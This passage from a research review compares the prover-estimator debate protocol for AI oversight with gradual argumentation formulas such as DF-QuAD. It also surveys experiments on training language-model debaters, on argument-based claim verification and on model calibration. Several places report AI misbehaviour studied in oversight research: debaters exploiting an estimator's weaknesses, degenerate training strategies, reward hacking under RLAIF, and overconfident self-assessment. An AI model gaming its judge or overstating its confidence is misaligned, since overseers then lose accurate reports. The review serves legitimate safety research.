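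Bob would give the third trial a lower probability, but the rules don't let him explain why or raise the issue of the patients' guesses. Alice could make a subclaim about the guesses, but she has no reason to unless it would expose an error in Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the exchange of argument and counterargument in the original debate proposal, and they hope later protocols can restore it. In the software example, the reviewer's objections about the library call and its version did most to narrow the dispute.

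### A smooth formula and a stable argument

Both fields have results about small errors having small effects. ρ-stability is a condition on an argument, and it allows for every way the errors in the subclaims might coincide. The slope limits that Potyka (2018) derived in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* are instead properties of a formula.

A claim that is the AND of ten subclaims, each with a probability of 0.9, corresponds to a graph in which the claim has a base score of 1 and ten attackers of strength 0.1. DF-QuAD gives the claim a score of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and quadratic energy gives it 0.50. Both rules are smooth. If every attacker's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the DF-QuAD score falls by 0.04 and the quadratic energy score falls by 0.05. But if exactly one of the ten subclaims must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the claim's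 real probability is 0. Each subclaim still has a probability of 0.9, so the scores stay at 0.35 and 0.50.

Varying the base scores doesn't reveal the problem. If each attacker can have any strength from 0 to 0.1, DF-QuAD returns values between 0.35 and 1. The true probability lies outside that range even though every input was exactly right, because the error is in how DF-QuAD combines the inputs.

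A flatter formula doesn't help either. A rule that gave every claim 0.5 would have a slope of zero, so it would be insensitive to mistakes, but an AND of ten subclaims would still fail whenever one of them did. The AND's ρ is 10 under any formula, because ρ depends on the aggregator and the true answers.

DF-QuAD's slope limit for this AND is also 10. When the attackers are very weak, DF-QuAD almost adds up their strengths, just as error probabilities add up under the worst correlation. For other aggregators, the slope limit and ρ differ. An OR of three true subclaims has a ρ of 1, but DF-QuAD's slope limit is 3. For the majority vote drawn as an OR of three pairs, ρ is 1.5, but the slope limits at the two levels multiply to 6.

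In trees of ANDs and ORs like these, the slope limits are never smaller than ρ, so one could use them as a safety margin. But they are only counts of how many times statements appear at the bottom of the graph. For a tree with q subclaims per claim and d levels, the limit is q^d, so one can't use it to identify the arguments for which ρ^d is much smaller and debate saves work.

The slope at a single point can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose each trial is 99% likely to be positive, and the vote is again drawn as an OR of pairs. DF-QuAD then puts the chance of a wrong majority at 0.0008%, but with the worst possible correlation between trials it is 1.5%. DF-QuAD is nearly flat at that point because several unlikely things would have to go wrong together, and it multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent.

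Slope limits do have a practical advantage over ρ, because anyone can calculate them from the graph and the base scores before knowing which statements are true. ρ depends on the true answers, so *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has to calculate it at the answers Alice gives, and she loses if it is too high. A gradual rule scores a fragile argument like any other, and a strength of 0.35 doesn't indicate that the real probability might be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

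### Strengths as probabilities

Several researchers have tried to give gradual scores a probabilistic meaning. Gabbay and Rodrigues (2015), in *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach*, start by translating a graph of attacks into logic. An argument holds if and only if none of its attackers holds, so its probability should equal the probability that none of them holds.

They then follow two methods. The first assumes all the arguments are independent, so the probability of each one is the product of (1 − P(y)) over its attackers y. This is DF-QuAD with a base score of 1 and no supporters. The second allows any joint distribution that satisfies the equation for every argument, so the attackers' probabilities only set limits. An argument's probability is at most 1 − P(y) for each attacker y, and at least 1 minus the sum of the attackers' probabilities. For three attackers with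 probability 0.1 each, the limits are 0.7 and 0.9, the same as for the AND of three trials.

Gabbay and Rodrigues describe a case in which John and Mary never come to the same party, each comes a quarter of the time, and half the time neither does. A guest who comes exactly when both are absent comes 50% of the time, but the product rule gives 56%. In a more extreme example, an argument has two attackers, each with a probability of one half. The product rule gives the argument a probability of one quarter, but if exactly one of the attackers always holds, its probability is 0. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for defending a false claim has the same structure, since exactly one of its two subclaims is false.

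The second method is the closest published counterpart to Bob's joint distribution. Gabbay and Rodrigues impose an equation on every argument, and this equation is the same consistency condition that the debate rewards test for an AND. However, their framework requires someone to supply a distribution over the entire graph, which for 30 arguments means about a billion combinations, while Bob only needs a distribution over the q subclaims in front of him. Their framework also has no opponent to look for mistakes in the distribution.

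Matthias Thimm had earlier proposed a looser scheme that keeps the upper and lower limits but drops the equation. It allows two arguments with exactly the same attackers to have different probabilities. Gabbay and Rodrigues rule this out because the same event would then have two probabilities.

The product is only one way of combining scores. *Encoding Argumentation Frameworks to Propositional Logic Systems* (2025) derives a whole class of rules from t-norms, the functions that stand for "and" in logics with degrees of truth. For the three trials, the product gives 0.729, taking the smallest score gives 0.9, and subtracting the three shortfalls of 0.1 from 1 gives 0.7. These are the probabilities for independent trials, the best correlation and the worst correlation, respectively. Choosing a t-norm therefore amounts to assuming the same correlation at every point in the graph.

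A gradual rule could be made safe against any correlation by using the third t-norm for AND and the largest score for OR. If the scores at the bottom were right, this rule would never overstate a claim's probability, but it would often understate it. For the majority vote, it gives 0.8 or 0.7, depending on how one draws the graph, while the probability under the worst correlation is 0.85.

The same paper mentions a geometrical rule that doesn't come from a t-norm in this way. For three attackers of 0.1 each, it gives 0.9986, because it multiplies odds of nine to one three times over. That would be right for three independent tests of a single fact that was as likely as not beforehand, but badly wrong for three separate facts that all have to be true. Both cases can produce the same graph with the same numbers.

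DF-QuAD's formula gives it a probabilistic reading in one further case, when a claim has a base score of 0.5 and both supporters and attackers, all independent. The claim counts as true if at least one supporter and no attacker holds, and as false if at least one attacker and no supporter holds. Otherwise, a fair coin toss decides. With a supporter of 0.9 and an attacker of 0.2, the claim is true outright 72% of the time. The coin decides another 26% of cases and makes the claim true in half of them, for a total of 85%. DF-QuAD also gives 0.85. But if the base score is 0.9 and the coin comes up "true" 90% of the time, the probability is 0.954, while DF-QuAD gives 0.970.

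### Why no formula of this kind can work

Two statements about a coin toss can each have a probability of one half. If both are that the coin landed heads, they are both true half the time. If one is that it landed heads and the other that it landed tails, they are never both true. Any formula that calculates the probability that both are true from only their individual probabilities must give the same answer in each case, so it must be wrong in at least one.

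In a logic with degrees of truth, this is acceptable, because the degree of a compound statement is supposed to depend only on the degrees of its parts. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) keeps degrees of truth and probabilities in separate layers. A gradual rule may allow several ways of scoring the arguments in a graph. Each score is a degree of truth, and probabilities apply to the ways of scoring. The approach is inspired by Lotfi Zadeh's probability of fuzzy events, which is an average degree. If an argument has a degree of 0.9 under one scoring and 0.5 under another, and the two are equally likely, its probability in Zadeh's sense is 0.7.

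Probabilistic argumentation assigns probabilities to the argument graph itself. *smProbLog* (2023) applies a probabilistic programming language to such problems. In *Graduality in Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), Spaans and Doder combine this approach with gradual rules to calculate the probability of each possible strength of an argument.

This approach gives the right answer for the three trials with a common test. There is a 10% chance that the argument about the faulty test belongs in the graph. If it does, it has a strength of 1, and under DF-QuAD all three trials and every claim about them drop to 0. If it doesn't, they all have a strength of 1. The average is 0.9 for AND, OR and the majority, regardless of how the vote is drawn. The approach can take a lot of computation, since 30 uncertain arguments already give about a billion versions of the graph.

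The average strength can also depend on the rule used to calculate it. Suppose three objections to a claim each have an independent 10% chance of belonging in the graph, and a strength of 1 if they do. DF-QuAD gives the claim an average strength of 0.729, the same as if all three objections were certainly present with a strength of 0.1. Quadratic energy gives 0.856 on average for the uncertain objections and 0.917 for the weak ones, so under that rule a 10% chance of a strong objection is not equivalent to a weak objection.

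Gabbay and Rodrigues call this the external view and think it could help in a negotiation, where one side has to guess which arguments the other has in mind. They call their own reading, in which the number is the value of the argument itself, the internal view. They are unsure how far this reading is justified. After showing that the product rule has the same form as the probability calculation, they ask, "Can we do this at all?" They note that the starting numbers in a graph might be probabilities, but might just as well be the results of a vote.

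### Other things a strength can measure

Prakken argues that researchers often fail to say what kind of strength they are modelling. An argument's logical strength is how well its premises and the surrounding arguments support the conclusion. Its dialectical strength is how well it stands up in a critical discussion, and its rhetorical strength is how well it persuades. These can conflict. For example, spelling out an extra step that the audience already accepts may persuade them, but it also gives an opponent one more thing to attack. Prakken also questions the assumption that an argument's base score and final score measure the same sort of thing, as they must for a rule to turn one into the other.

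In his example, one argument has a single premise with one supporter. Another has two premises, with two supporters for the first and none for the second. By the common principle that more supporters make an argument stronger, the second argument is stronger, even though one of its premises has no support. An aggregator that treats the conclusion as an AND of the two premises would prevent this, because extra support for the first premise can't make up for the lack of support for the second.

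Aggregators are stricter than support in another way. In a second example, John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports the premise that Nixon was a Quaker by saying that he regularly attended a Quaker church, and Bob replies that Nixon only went to please his wife. Prakken doubts that the failure of Mary's argument should always count against John's. He thinks it should have no effect if the audience already accepts that Nixon was a Quaker. In a recursive debate, the subclaims have to settle whether the claim is true or false. If church attendance were the only subclaim under "Nixon was a Quaker", a false subclaim would make the claim false. An honest Alice therefore can't offer a reason that supports the claim without settling it, though anyone can add such a reason to an argument graph.

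Prakken's later paper *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* (2024) measures dialectical strength by the number of ways opponents could successfully attack an argument if the graph grew. This measure violates most of the principles other researchers have proposed for argument strength. It is closer to ρ than to a gradual score, since ρ also depends on the ways errors could overturn a claim. Such measures can differ sharply from a probability. If ten subclaims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, their AND is at least 99% probable however they are correlated, but its ρ is 10 when all ten are true.

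## Tests with language models

The soundness theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training would produce it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) reports the first attempt to train one, with language models in both roles. The models learned almost nothing, but the experiment departs from the protocol in so many ways that its failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

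### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of three and eight billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct, and the debaters then worked down a tree of subclaims. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge at the bottom of the tree.

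Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the debaters held three debates on every question in a batch, and the estimator then learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth round, the prover trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

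Early in training, the estimator learned to avoid some of its worst Brier scores, but its scores kept fluctuating after that, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its outputs barely changed from those of the original model, and Guan and Hou thought an untrained prover would have behaved much the same. The larger models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

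Guan and Hou include one debate from the three-billion-parameter model. The first subclaim doesn't represent the claim above it, and the next has no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probability estimates stay near 50% even though the passage is in its prompt.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But their results don't show the prover learning to exploit anything, because it barely changed. The wandering subclaims may just be what a small model writes when it has to break up a claim about a long text. The guesses near 50% aren't an exploit either. If about half the subclaims are true and the estimator can't tell which, guessing 50% gives it the best Brier score.

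*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports a clearer case of a degenerate strategy. In its setup, several models discuss a question and see how confident the others are. During training, the models stopped responding to each other's reasoning and wrote only a final answer.

As baselines, Guan and Hou also describe a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim. They give no results for either and don't report how often the trained debaters reached the right answer. They compare the trained debaters only with the same models before training. Even in that comparison, some debates got a perfect Brier score only because the estimator failed to state a valid probability.

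### How the experiment differs from the theorem

Guan and Hou gave the two models separate rewards rather than zero-sum ones, and they describe no step in which the prover says whether a probability is too high or too low. A prover rewarded only for the size of the errors can earn points from subclaims that nobody can judge, as in the example of the long number. They also don't mention the reward for catching inconsistencies between levels.

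The training labels can also be wrong. Guan and Hou say the judge's verdict on the last claim also determines the labels for the claims above it on the path. But a true subclaim proves the claim above it only if the aggregator is something like OR, and they don't specify an aggregator. An estimator could rightly doubt a wrong answer and still lose points because the debate happened to end on a true detail from the passage. Such labels may do a lot of damage, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that learning through debate is brittle, and that a slightly unreliable verifier can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

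The set-up doesn't ensure that the arguments are stable. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou had the judge check the last claim several times and took a majority vote. This makes the verdict on that claim more consistent but doesn't limit how errors in several subclaims combine. The set-up also has no aggregator, so ρ can't be calculated.

The order of training is the closest match. The prover leads and the estimator gets five updates for each of the prover's, in line with the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But the estimator was right 60% of the time, so it probably wasn't close to a best response. Under this schedule, the prover also got only twenty updates in 100 rounds, which may partly explain why it changed so little.

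Unlike the theorem's Bob, Guan and Hou's estimator was no more powerful than the prover, and they don't say that it consulted the prover. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems. They found that even under simpler rules, a critic helped the judge only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and the later rebuttals made no difference.

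Guan and Hou worked from the 2025 version of the protocol, which predates the corrections to its definition of stability and its rewards. This hardly affects their results, because their rewards follow neither that version nor the corrected one.

The experiment shows that small models don't learn these roles from noisy labels and a few updates, but it can't show whether soundness or completeness holds in practice. A test of soundness would need a prover defending a known falsehood, ideally with an obfuscated argument, and a test of completeness would need a prover with a known stable argument. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used shallow trees and had no benchmark with hidden flaws, and they say their results don't refute the framework. But they also call the failure structural and attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how gradient-based training works. To test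 that explanation, they would have had to put the protocol's incentives into the rewards.

In further work, they plan to address the most likely sources of trouble first. They would make sure that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then train the estimator by itself on a set of coherent subclaims, and only later train the prover against it.

Reinforcement learning can work for other forms of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters this way and found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training, as the judge remained hard to exploit.

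### Scoring arguments that a model wrote

Gradual argumentation is easier to test, because the formula needs no training. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for one argument for a claim and one against it. The same model rated each argument from 0 to 100%. DF-QuAD then combined these ratings with the claim's base score, which was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. The claim counted as true if its resulting strength was above 0.5. In a deeper version, each of the two arguments also had one argument supporting it and one attacking it.

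One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument gets 0.85, the attacking argument gets 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim's base score was about 0.71. The same two arguments would have raised a neutral base score of 0.5 to only 0.575.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three collections of 500 claims, about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical exams. Half the claims in each collection were true. They also ran GPT-4o on the medical claims, for a total of 22 combinations of model and collection. Averaged over all of them, their results are:

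| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model reasons step by step, then answers | 69% |
| Model answers directly | 67% |
| Model states its confidence in the claim, with no arguments | 66% |
| One level of arguments, with that confidence as the base score | 67% |
| Two levels of arguments, with that confidence as the base score | 66% |
| One level of arguments, neutral base score | 61% |
| Two levels of arguments, neutral base score | 62% |

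Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the claim starts with a neutral score, the arguments raise accuracy to 61%, so they contain some information. But once the calculation includes the model's confidence in the claim, adding arguments improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Users do gain the ability to see and change the reasons for a verdict. In one case, the method wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true.

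Freedman and colleagues repeated the tests with quadratic energy. With one level and a neutral base score, both rules necessarily gave the same accuracy for every model, because under either rule the claim ends above 0.5 exactly when its supporter is stronger than its attacker. In the other settings, individual results differed by up to five points, but the averages differed by less than half a point. Freedman and colleagues call quadratic energy slightly worse, though the averages slightly favour it. Every argument with children had one supporter and one attacker, so these tests leave out the cases where the two rules disagree most, such as ten moderate attackers against three strong supporters.

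The ratings matter more than the rule, and asking the model is only one way to get them. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking with three methods that generate ten answers and measure how well they agree. Asking gave the highest accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, collection and setting, and wasn't significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. The models were small, and each experiment was run only once.

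Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure how well the final strengths work as probabilities. With simple asking, GPT-4o mini did well on the common misconceptions, scoring 0.135. Gemma 2 got 58% of the medical claims right with two levels of arguments, but its Brier score was 0.353, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a strength falls, so it can improve while the Brier score gets worse. On the multi-step questions, replacing the neutral base score with Llama 3.1's own confidence raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 60.0% but worsened its Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324.

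### Predicting how debates ended

In November 2026, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* reported tests of newer models on arguments drawn from real debates. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read a transcript and wrote an argument from each speaker's point of view. In the two-level version, it then wrote one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, aimed at first-level arguments. It also supplied the base scores of these arguments and the weights on the arrows. The top claim got its base score from Perplexity Decider, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. DF-QuAD calculated the result.

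The 2,186 test questions came from six collections and asked about outcomes, such as which side won a debate, whether a reply changed someone's mind, or what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. With two levels of arguments, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speakers' arguments, base score from Perplexity Decider | 78.4% |
| Perplexity Decider alone | 77.0% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral base score | 74.8% |
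| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after reading the speakers' arguments | 73.9% |
| Freedman and colleagues' method, neutral base score | 64.6% |

The base score again accounts for most of the result. The full method gets only 31 more questions right than Perplexity Decider alone. With a neutral base score, the full method does 3.7 points worse. The arguments helped most when Perplexity Decider's confidence was low. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, adding the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

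A small change can decide the answer, as in a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The side in favour won over more of the audience, but Perplexity Decider gave that outcome a probability of 0.385. Two rebuttals weakened arguments on the opposing side and raised the final strength from 0.492 to 0.526, just enough for a correct answer.

The study gives some evidence for using a formula. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 73.9% when it judged from the arguments alone, and 75.1% when it also saw the graph, weights and all the scores. DF-QuAD got 78.4% from the same material. But most of these questions are about who persuaded an audience or a court. In Prakken's terms, they test rhetorical strength more than logical strength, so a method that predicts winners well may not be good at finding the truth.

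On questions of fact, the formula had no clear advantage. In the same study, models also checked claims against ten pieces of evidence from the web, and this time quadratic energy was used to combine the scores. On one of three collections, this method got 69.5%, compared with 78.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the same evidence. It was slightly behind on the second (76.4% against 78.0%) and slightly ahead on the third (84.0% against 83.0%). The study's other method did best on the first collection, with 80.3%. It uses an argument graph only to mark which evidence to accept, and the language model decides the verdict.

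The study used DF-QuAD for the debates and quadratic energy for the web evidence, so it can't show whether the choice between them mattered.

### How good the stated probabilities are

In practice, Bob's estimates and the base scores in an argument graph both come from a language model. Models are often too confident, especially about their own success. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, each debater gave a private estimate of its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average about 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

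Models that debated copies of themselves put their chance of winning at 64.1% on average at the start and 75.2% at the end. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%. College debaters in an earlier study also overrated their chances, at 65% on average, though their answers varied much more than the models' did.

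Bob only judges Alice's claims, so he has no case of his own to overrate. The finding is more worrying for Freedman and colleagues' method, in which a model rates arguments it has just written.

Bob's role is closer to an auditor's, and there is some evidence that a model's confidence is less informative in that role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini argue for a score for a student essay and then, as an auditor, criticise that argument. GPT-5 mini rated the reasoning in both roles. They measured confidence by the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to each word or part of a word as it wrote. The average correlation between confidence and the quality of the reasoning was 0.34 when the model argued for a score and 0.18 when it was the auditor. Given one seriously flawed response and one without such a flaw, the flawed one had lower confidence 80%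 of the time when the model argued for a score and 63% of the time when it was the auditor, compared with 50% by chance.

These figures are probably too high, since Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each role. They also come from a single task and an old model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar but more direct source for Bob's estimates. After each step of an argument, one would ask the model whether the step is true and use the probability it gives to that answer. Confidence averaged over a whole written critique could easily be a worse guide than this probability.

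Newer models' probabilities can still be far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% each time. Its estimates were more useful for ranking the problems. When one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The study probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing problems by the model's own estimates favors those whose difficulty it underestimated.

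If Bob gave these estimates for claims that were true 10.3% of the time, Alice could call them all too high and gain 0.51 on average, without knowing any geometry. A gradual rule would use the 61.7% uncorrected. If the estimates are reliable only as a ranking, one can correct their values using past cases with known outcomes, but neither method includes this step.

Results on ordinary questions are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to tell from the text which answer a teenager had written.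 For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to being right or was higher when they were wrong.

Reinforcement learning may add to the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes research finding that imitating examples tends to produce calibrated models, while learning from rewards makes them overconfident. It may therefore have been sensible for Guan and Hou to train the estimator directly on its Brier score, even though this departs from the protocol. The protocol's own payoffs also penalize overconfidence, but only when the prover detects it, which a prover that barely learns will rarely do.

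### No test on the same task

No published experiment seems to compare prover-estimator debate with gradual argumentation on the same task. Guan and Hou planned comparisons with direct answers and ordinary debate. The November study compared gradual rules with direct answers, voting and other uses of argument graphs. The two studies' accuracies can't substitute for a direct comparison, because Guan and Hou's 60% is for a very small model judging single subclaims about long passages, while the November study's 78.4% is for much stronger models predicting how debates ended.
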